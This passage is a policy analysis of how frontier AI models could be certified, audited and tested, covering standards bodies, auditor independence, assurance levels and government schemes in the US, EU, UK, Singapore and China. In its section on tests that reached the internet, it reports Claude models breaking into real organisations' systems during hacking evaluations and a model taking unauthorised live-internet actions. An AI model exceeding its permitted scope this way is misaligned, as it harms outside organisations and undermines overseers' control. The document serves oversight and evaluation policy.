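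Anthropic's recent releases show how short a certificate's useful life could be. Artificial Analysis (2026) published its results for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) followed in September, and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. A certificate issued on the day of release would have applied to the newest version for about three months for Fable 5 and about two for Fable 5.1. If Fable 5's certificate had taken as long as the one for the Go language's encryption module under FIPS 140, it would have arrived in May 2027.

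A certificate would also have to state exactly what the laboratory tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A test of the underlying model's capabilities could cover both products, but a test of one product's safeguards would not cover the other.

When Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request, the system could pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis found that this happened in about 8% of its evaluation tasks, mostly scientific questions, so the resulting score reflects both models. Anthropic could change that score by adjusting the safeguards, without retraining either model.

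Some of the experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed thought it might be better to certify the organisation than its language models, because the models change so often. A company's procedures change more slowly, so the certificate would stay valid for longer. But like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it wouldn't be evidence of what the newest model can do.

### What speed costs

ISO/IEC's faster routes require less agreement. Suppose all 45 participating countries in SC 42 vote, none abstains and no other country takes part. An International Standard then needs 34 votes in favour, because no more than a quarter of the votes may be negative. A technical specification needs 30. A publicly available specification (PAS) needs only 23, so a company could follow an ISO/IEC document that 22 of the 45 countries had voted against.

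Roberts and Ziosi warn that the faster routes also make it easier for companies to capture the process, because the documents get less scrutiny. A group of frontier developers could write a test that suited its members, publish it and offer it to the committee as a PAS, and the committee might never revise it. ISO/IEC also allows competing specifications on the same subject, so a developer could choose the easiest one to pass.

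The slow procedure also favours large firms. One interviewee compared the well-paid experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards for large technology companies with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Some of these companies place staff in the delegations of several countries, each of which has one vote. A shorter process with fewer meetings would cost a small organisation less, but would also give it less time to spot a weak test and find allies. NIST hopes to avoid this trade-off by consulting widely before a committee starts work. Some civil society groups told Roberts and Ziosi that such consultations give them little influence unless they can also take part in the committee.

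Involving fewer countries can also save time. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy brief, compares three groups on how quickly they could respond, how legitimate their standards would be and how much expertise they have. It rates a group of like-minded countries that signed a declaration in Seoul, including Korea, the US and the UK, high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy. A worldwide group like SC 42 gets the opposite ratings. A group that includes both the US and China falls between them on speed and legitimacy.

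These ratings are based on judgement, but the trade-off is plausible. The brief suggests that the like-minded group could set safety thresholds for frontier models, since its members have similar attitudes to risk. That would give the decision that depends most on values to the group with the least legitimacy. China, which has its own frontier developers, would have no part in setting the thresholds and little reason to enforce them.

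## Who is competent and independent enough to run the tests?

A laboratory that tests phones needs calibrated instruments, a shielded room and a few sample phones, whereas one that tests frontier models needs rare specialists, a lot of computing power and the developer's cooperation. Few organisations have both the specialists and the computing power, and none can count on developers to cooperate.

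### What the work requires

The specialists have to understand both AI and the danger being tested. A biologist can tell whether a model's answer would help somebody grow a pathogen, but may not know how to get the model's best answer. Some tests also need classified knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum thinks outside assessors may be particularly helpful with these tests, because developers may lack the data or expertise. For example, a company can't easily check its model's answers about nuclear weapons if its staff aren't cleared to see the information needed to judge them.

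Access to a model broadly takes three forms: black-box access lets testers send prompts and read the replies, white-box access lets them inspect the model's weights and internal activity, and gray-box access falls in between. Brundage and colleagues found that in December 2025 most outside evaluators could do no more than ordinary users. This seriously limits their testing, because the safeguards on a public model block many of the requests they need to make. To learn what the model could do if those safeguards failed, testers need a version without them.

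Testers also need records and interviews with staff. A tester who sees only the model can't find out whether the company repeated a test until it got a reassuring score, or whether it already uses a more capable model internally.

All this access creates security risks, because someone could steal the weights or use a model without safeguards to cause harm. Brundage and colleagues suggest that testers work on the developer's premises, on monitored computers or in "secure enclaves", protected hardware that lets each side keep its secrets from the other. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried such enclaves, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. The set-up should also stop the developer from watching the tests, because a developer that saw the questions could train its next model on them.

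### Four kinds of tester

| Tester | Main strength | Main weakness for frontier tests |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional certifiers, such as BSI | Established procedures and accreditation | Little experience of drawing out dangerous abilities |
| Audit firms, such as PwC | Practice in reviewing confidential records | They need outside specialists, and may also sell consulting to the companies they audit |
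| Specialist evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception | Skill in testing frontier models | They are small and depend on developers for access |
| AI safety institutes | Public funding and possible access to classified knowledge | Their resources vary widely, and they often depend on developers for access too |

Certifiers and audit firms know how to run an audit, while specialist evaluators and institutes know how to test a model, so Brundage and colleagues recommend teams that combine these skills. A large professional firm could bring in specialists in biology or hacking, and one lead auditor would be responsible for the whole result. They also see academic researchers as a large pool of talent, though many would need training in audit methods.

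The paper proposes that private organisations do most of the auditing and governments oversee them. It argues that most governments struggle to hire enough experts and to keep up with new models, which is true of Korea's small institute but not of Britain's much larger one. It also argues that private auditing avoids giving one institution too much power over AI. Its many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could all gain work from private audits, although not every author endorses every claim.

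### What a frontier audit would examine

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep, secure access to non-public information, so even a skilled tester who uses only the public chatbot isn't auditing in this sense. The audit should cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

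They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a finding that is correct for one model on the day of the test can mislead readers about the company's overall safety. Suppose an auditor tests a public chatbot and correctly finds that its safeguards are strong. The company may also use a research model internally with wider permissions and weaker safeguards. It may give the chatbot a new tool a week later, or an attacker may steal the weights and run the model with no safeguards.

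The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support:

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of one system, with the option to switch off filters; a few internal documents and interviews | Abilities that take sophisticated elicitation to find; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
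| AAL-2 | Months | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use; interviews across the company | Problems in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; the right to examine any decision | Tampered monitoring or hardware; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
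| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing; surprise inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks whether staff followed the release procedure, which would expose sloppiness or selective reporting. Only the top two levels are meant to deal with a company that tries to deceive the auditor. AAL-4 draws on methods from arms control and might be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

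Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, which might mean those within three months of the state of the art. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, and the higher levels possibly in 2027 if serious investment began soon. They describe their cost figures as very uncertain.

As in Common Criteria, a higher level means closer scrutiny, not a safer product, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. The levels also don't set a pass mark. Auditors would have to measure companies mostly against the companies' own policies because, as Brundage and colleagues note, existing laws contain few substantive safety standards.

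### Lessons from older industries

Much of the proposal responds to failures in other industries. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, regulators had let the manufacturer certify too much of its own work, and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns. Enron and Wirecard collapsed after their auditors had missed fraud. Brundage and colleagues warn about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients. They also warn that the public tends to think a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise much less. Stating the AAL in each report is partly meant to prevent the same misunderstanding about AI audits.

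They also find more encouraging examples. Companies pay independent laboratories such as UL to test consumer products when buyers avoid products without a trusted mark. Companies also hire penetration testers to break into their systems, look for weaknesses that no checklist mentions, and help fix them. This approach is better suited to testing a model's safeguards than a fixed conformance test is.

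The United States began requiring approval of medicines before sale only after a toxic drug killed more than 100 people in 1937. Brundage and colleagues hope that frontier AI auditing can develop without a disaster to prompt it.

### When developers want outside help

The Frontier Model Forum, more cautiously, says outside assessments can complement a developer's safety work but not replace it, and that developers should use them "where appropriate". A limited check of the developer's own tests may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold. A model near or past a threshold might also benefit from assessment by outsiders using their own methods.

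This caution is partly practical. To repeat a developer's test exactly, an assessor may need a near-identical version of the model, the original prompts and the scoring rules, some of which the developer may be unable to share securely. The Forum's alternative is to review the method, which requires less access. A reviewer can ask, for instance, whether a hacking exercise tests real attack skills or only puzzle-solving, but won't catch a mistake in the software without running the test.

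The two accounts agree on most technical points but differ on who decides when to bring in outsiders and how deeply they look. The Forum's account leaves both decisions to the developer. Brundage and colleagues want a minimum level of outside scrutiny for every frontier developer, since those that most need it may be the least likely to ask for it. The Forum represents the companies that would have to give outsiders access, but its practical objections would still apply to a compulsory system.

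### Tests that reached the internet

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity tests after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had got into another company's systems during testing. Anthropic found six test runs out of 141,006 in which Claude models had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies, and their instructions stated that they had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner had left the test machines online, and neither company had noticed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

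The first search also missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. The same partner had built all four tests. In its September assessment, Anthropic partly blamed the models, which had discounted evidence that their targets were real. But it believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test machines had been cut off from the internet as intended.

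Testing a frontier model puts outsiders at more risk than testing a phone does, particularly in a hacking test, because testers switch off the model's safeguards to measure its full ability. The laboratory therefore needs to contain the model as well as measure it, somewhat like a laboratory that handles pathogens. Poor containment also spoils the measurement, because a model that attacks a real company isn't doing the exercise the testers meant to score.

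Government testers have had trouble too. In August, the UK institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. In that case, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them under new conditions. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), testers should:

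- check before every evaluation that the test environment is sealed
- confirm that the task can be solved, because a model faced with an impossible task may look for a way around it
- tell the model what it must not touch, instead of merely telling it that it has no internet access
- monitor the model as it works, and stop the run if it goes beyond its limits

The developer under test currently sets the conditions for its testers and can turn away those who don't accept them. The conditions are sensible, but a developer could use the same power to exclude a tester it found inconvenient. An accreditation body could turn these conditions into requirements for laboratories.

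Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents. METR gets wide access to transcripts, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides consent, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. These terms are generous by the field's standards, but they still depend on the company's goodwill.

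### Singapore accredits testing firms

Buyers of AI testing can't easily tell a good tester from a bad one. BSI (2025) describes concern about a "wild west" of unaccredited AI auditors, though BSI is an accredited certifier and benefits if buyers share that concern. Accreditation is the usual remedy, and Singapore now offers it to firms that test AI.

The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of Singapore's telecom and media regulator, IMDA, runs the country's scheme for certifying private AI testing firms. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reported in May that the scheme would start in the third quarter. It started on 14 October, two weeks late. The first five firms were AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

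AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* assesses whether a firm has the technical ability to provide the testing services it claims to offer, using guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The foundation also examines the firm's track record, finances, capacity and commitment to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months.

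Each accreditation covers only specific kinds of testing. A firm might qualify to test whether a bank's chatbot gives reliable answers without being competent to test whether an AI agent stays within its permissions. The foundation also warns that a test by an accredited firm doesn't guarantee a system is safe, doesn't cover later updates, and leaves the buyer responsible for deciding which risks to accept.

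The scheme is for firms that test generative AI applications, such as a hospital's assistant or a recruiter's screening tool, so it doesn't really cover frontier models. The published criteria don't require a firm to show that it can protect a developer's weights, contain a model that has no safeguards, or bring out a model's ability to help with a biological weapon. One of the five firms may be able to do all of this, but the accreditation wouldn't be evidence of it.

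Singapore could add a frontier category later, since firms are already accredited for specific types of test and must renew every year. Finding assessors who know more about frontier testing than the applicants do would be harder. The foundation could also be reluctant to reject applicants or withdraw an accreditation, because it introduces accredited firms to possible customers and wants the industry to grow.

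CREST, an accreditation body for cybersecurity firms, started a similar scheme in August 2026. It assesses the expertise, staff, methods and governance of firms that test the security of generative AI systems (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). By November, four firms had qualified (Salivio, 2026, *Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade*). These firms probably have more of the hacking skills that frontier tests require, but CREST's scheme, too, focuses on AI in products and business processes.

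The UK government is taking smaller steps. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, it asks a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for AI assessors, and to work out what information assessors need from developers. Certification of individual professionals may follow. Another option is to certify particular processes, such as a bias audit, which would quickly bring some consistency. But many of the best frontier testers are small, and ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, notes in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* that the cost could put small firms at a disadvantage.

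### Audits for customers and insurers

Companies that sell software to other companies often need a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the seller's controls over security and related matters. Customers usually require the report, rather than the law. Each seller describes its own system and controls, so accountants may examine very different things at different companies.

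AIUC-1, a standard from the AI Underwriting Company, applies this commercial approach to AI agents and ties it to insurance. Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work for that company, mention its underwriting standard as an example of how insurers could offer better terms to businesses that use audited AI. An insurer has a stronger reason to want an honest audit than a certifier paid by the vendor, because the insurer pays if the audit misses something.

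SOC 2 and AIUC-1 could work well together for businesses that deploy AI agents, with SOC 2 covering the company's ordinary security and AIUC-1 covering the agent. But a customer would learn little from either about the frontier model underneath. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has audited that model too.

Insurance also works best for losses that are common enough to price, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files. Nobody has claims data on AI-assisted pandemics, and the damage could far exceed any insurer's reserves. Some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI from their coverage altogether. Brundage and colleagues accept that insurance is better suited to the everyday risks of using AI than to the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

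### Who pays the tester

The developer usually arranges the test and often pays for it. Brundage and colleagues say that payment must not depend on the result, a rule that also appears in AEF-1, an early standard for frontier evaluators. They add that this rule isn't enough. An evaluator who hopes for another contract, or just for access to the next model, still has a reason to go easy on the developer. For METR and the government institutes, the hope of future access is a reason even when the developer doesn't pay them.

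Financial auditors limit how much of their income may come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. Frontier AI has too few developers for this limit to work easily. An auditor whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven clients to stay under 15%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that auditors could also take other work.

Staff have conflicts of interest too. Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the developers and still own shares, which they may be unable to sell quickly if the company is private. Banning everyone who holds shares would leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other experts contribute if they disclose their holdings. A recent employee could advise on a narrow technical question without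 leading the audit.

Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which would pay the assessors. The fund needn't be large, since two AAL-2 audits a year for ten developers would cost $20 million at $1 million per audit. The proposal would have the Frontier Model Forum start the fund, so the fund would need managers whom the developers couldn't appoint or dismiss. Otherwise the tested companies would still choose, as a group, whom to pay. A fund also wouldn't solve the problem of access.

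### Who chooses the tester and publishes the results

A developer that can choose its auditor may choose a lenient one. PTCRB runs the same risk when phone makers pick their laboratory, but a frontier auditor has much more room for judgement, so leniency is harder to detect.

Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms that guarantee every auditor a minimum of access and independence. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that the United States created after Enron to oversee financial auditors. This government-backed non-profit could accredit auditors, inspect their work, fine them and withdraw their credentials. It could check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. That would be a stronger check than Singapore's annual renewal, but it would be expensive and take up the time of scarce experts. Financial auditing still has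 conflicts of interest after two decades of such oversight, so a similar board for AI would reduce them but not eliminate them.

Developers also often influence what testers may publish. Brundage and colleagues found that most assessments take place under confidential contracts, and that companies sometimes don't name the evaluator. Readers of the company's report then can't ask what the evaluator found or left out.

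Test reports shouldn't be published in full, because details of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much openness as possible by default. According to AISI's summary of the recommendation, the institute would still withhold sensitive details of weapons tests and ways to bypass safeguards. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The company would publish a shorter version, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. The auditor's statement is the most useful part because it stops the company from quoting only the good news.

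Auditors may also be afraid to publish. A small non-profit whose honest report lowered a developer's share price could face a lawsuit it couldn't afford. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow recognised practice. The protection would not cover careless auditors, because people harmed by a model might then be unable to sue anybody.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors count it against a developer if it refuses without good reason to show them something. Financial auditors already qualify their opinion, or decline to give one, when a client withholds evidence. The rule would give developers a reason to cooperate even where no law requires it, but only once they have agreed to an audit.

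## How are governments having frontier models checked now?

Most governments still need the developer's agreement to test a frontier model. This is true of the American and British institutes, and the developer decides what to do about their results. The European Union has a legal right to test models. China keeps unregistered chatbots off its market, but its registration test mainly checks for forbidden content.

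### What CAISI tests

The American AI Safety Institute became CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026. The extra S stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the institute renegotiated the 2024 agreements to fit the administration's priorities.

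By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that are still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings. CAISI has much better access than most private evaluators.

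CAISI's evaluations are unclassified and focus on hacking, biological risks and chemical weapons. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also gives it the job of assessing rival countries' models and helping to ensure American dominance of international AI standards. Other governments may therefore hesitate to treat CAISI as a neutral tester.

CAISI doesn't write every test itself. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI, developed one called DualChem with CAISI's staff, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose chemistry as the subject, and experts then put together 600 realistic questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, where the same answer could help someone make a useful or harmful substance.

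Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even the questions they flagged as having a possible harmful use. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

Scale keeps the questions secret. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, says the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. No agency has announced a score at which a model would count as too helpful with chemistry, so for now the developer decides whether 67% is a problem.

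CAISI still publishes methods. On 24 November 2026 it released NIST's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covers how to measure "uplift", the help a model gives people beyond what they could do without it. The draft is open for comment until 22 February. But CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

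*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, describes other difficulties. CAISI lost a director within days of the appointment in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. Two unnamed former officials said that its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could tone down findings that embarrass the industry, while others think the arrangement might bring CAISI more attention and money. Its budget is small, at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

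### A classified test for hacking

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered a separate set of tests for hacking ability. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials. NIST has only a consulting role in writing the test.

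The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of power grids or hospitals, for example, can use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems first. All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or clearance for new models. A developer can therefore release a covered model regardless of the test results.

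The government had considered going further. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), an earlier draft asked for 90 days of access, and the White House shelved a version of the order two weeks before the signing after companies complained of overregulation. Some officials had publicly compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. Thirty days is enough for prepared tests and perhaps some deeper work, and is about as long as the lightest audit Brundage and colleagues propose.

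The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was final. But Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use, or when companies would start. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director declined to name the participating companies, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

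A day earlier, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations from across the political spectrum had asked the president to release the framework. They accept that the government may need to withhold some parts for security, but want to know the standards, the requirements and how the process works. They also argue that rules known only to the largest developers put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

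The distinction they draw is reasonable, because publishing the hacking tasks would spoil the test and might help attackers, while publishing who may take part and how long testing lasts would do neither. The NSA also defends American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so a model that is very good at hacking is both a danger to it and a useful tool. The secrecy makes it hard to tell how the agency balances these interests.

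### Six companies promise to hire auditors

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, isn't among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that each company should have:

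- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, in training and in use, including whether it breaks into systems it shouldn't
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems

The accord adds no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they must have minimum internal standards for their controls, and they will "aim" to have the board committee meet. Stan (2026),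 in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Oddly, each company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor will presumably use. The companies write those standards themselves, and have agreed to meet regularly to work on common ones. An auditor could confirm that a company monitors its models for hacking, as it promised, without asking whether the promise was adequate.

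Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the accord but objects that it doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree with the auditor to leave the largest risks out of the audit. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships, published methods and a review of the auditors' work, with accreditation where appropriate.

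Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from such rules. Her objection is still a good one, and Brundage and colleagues raise much the same objection about frontier auditing in general. Accreditation would help less than she implies, because existing schemes don't show that a firm can bring out a model's dangerous abilities.

### State laws and bills in Congress

Some states have turned similar promises into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, or 0.2% of annual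 revenue for a company at the revenue threshold.

Neither law sets a test or a pass mark. The developer writes its framework, runs its evaluations and decides whether to release the model. The state can punish the developer for failing to publish or report, so outsiders at least have something to compare its conduct with.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A developer could quietly drop the accord's promise, but one covered by the Illinois law will have to keep commissioning audits.

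The delay until 2028 gives auditors about a year and a half from the law's signing to prepare. They need that time because no standards body has published criteria for judging whether a developer's risk decisions are good enough. Without such criteria, auditors will probably check each company mostly against its own framework. Annual audits will also miss most of the new models a developer releases in between.

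Congress could still override the states. In June a bipartisan discussion draft proposed to suspend some state AI laws temporarily, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted. But the three main bills and drafts on frontier AI that were under discussion in early December would all leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

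- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to others.

None of these proposals is law. Schiff's bill comes closest to type approval, but it would need an agreed test, a competent tester and a pass/fail limit, all of which the phone approval system already has.

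### The EU can demand access

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Korea's act. A developer can try to show that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach are comparable, so the EU's rules could cover capable models that Korea's act leaves out.

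The EU AI Act requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act calls for "standardised protocols" in these evaluations, but there is no harmonised standard for them. For now, developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission and the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that don't sign must show compliance by other means. Meta chose not to sign the code when it was published.

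Signatories must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation. Each developer defines its own risk levels in advance and decides which are acceptable. It then tests the model, drawing out its capabilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could. It reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but doesn't have to wait for approval.

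The Code also requires outside evaluators. They need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security, but not accreditation. This partly answers Desai's question about who they should be. The developer must give them adequate access, information and time, with 20 working days as a guide for most tests, and may not study the evaluators' test questions and results without permission.

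A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second is when it has searched early and openly for qualified evaluators and found none, though it must then account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The first exception avoids needless repetition when a developer releases a small update every two months, but it also lets the developer decide whether its own model is as safe as the earlier one, which is the judgement outsiders would most want to check.

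From August 2026, the EU AI Act gives the AI Office enforcement powers that let it overrule the developer. The Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, with access that may extend to the source code. The Commission can then order the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

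This is close to how the EU treats phones, which the authorities can also test and withdraw after they go on sale. France's radio agency used that power against the iPhone 12, but it had an agreed unit of measurement and an undisputed limit. The AI Office would have to argue with a developer about whether the elicitation was fair and whether the risk was too high. A recall also works only while the developer controls the model, since nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded.

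### Why the EU didn't use notified bodies

Lawmakers sent some high-risk systems to notified bodies but not these models, partly because the AI Act began as a product law. The Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT, and sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. A notified body can check whether a scanner recognises fingerprints accurately enough, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose to check.

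Politics also shaped the EU's rules for these models. When the European Parliament and the member states negotiated them in 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding requirements and preferred codes of conduct. The final law imposes binding duties and leaves the details to a code.

The Act's preamble gives the more practical reason that supervision by the Commission makes the best use of expertise gathered at EU level. Few companies develop frontier models and few people can test them, so spreading the work across dozens of private certifiers in 27 countries would have made little sense. Those certifiers would also have had no standard to test against, and there still isn't one. The drawback is that no outsider has to confirm that a model is acceptable before it goes on sale.

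### China's pass marks

Since August 2023, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has required companies to register generative AI services that are offered to the public in mainland China and could influence public opinion or mobilise people. That includes most public chatbots. A company must complete a security assessment before registering, and must then display the model's name and registration number, much as a Korean phone carries the KC mark.

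TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote the test. It issued its requirements as a technical document in February 2024, and a national standard based on them, GB/T 45654, took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document has something that almost every Western arrangement lacks, a set of numerical pass marks:

| What the assessor checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
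| Training data, by human review | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last line stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. The samples are small enough for luck to matter. A model that refuses only 93% of the questions it should refuse would still pass a 300-question test about one time in ten.

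The test questions cover 31 risks in five groups. The one that gets the most attention is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to undermine state power. The others are discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

These pass marks don't measure how well a model can break into a network, how much it would help somebody grow a pathogen, or how it behaves as an agent. The document urges developers to watch for long-term dangers, including models that deceive people or copy themselves and the use of models to make malware or biological weapons, but it has no test for them. The questions a model should refuse may include one about weapons, but a single refusal doesn't show that the safeguard would survive a determined attacker. A model that a company uses only internally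 doesn't need to be registered.

The provider can carry out the assessment itself or hire another organisation to do it, and the regulator can put its own questions to the model before deciding. One organisation a provider could hire is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. CAICT began as a telecom research academy, and its laboratories test phones and network equipment. It now also assesses AI models, and in 2024 it worked with an industry alliance to launch a safety benchmark that mainly tests for harmful content and information leaks.

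China is the nearest case to the telecom model. A standards committee writes the test, the telecom laboratory CAICT can help run it, and a regulator keeps products that fail off the market. But CAICT's role in registration is optional, and products don't have to pass its own benchmark to enter the market. The system works partly because the Chinese government has decided what it wants to forbid and because checking a chatbot's answers takes fairly little work. For dangerous capabilities, the government hasn't decided what to forbid, and testing takes more work.

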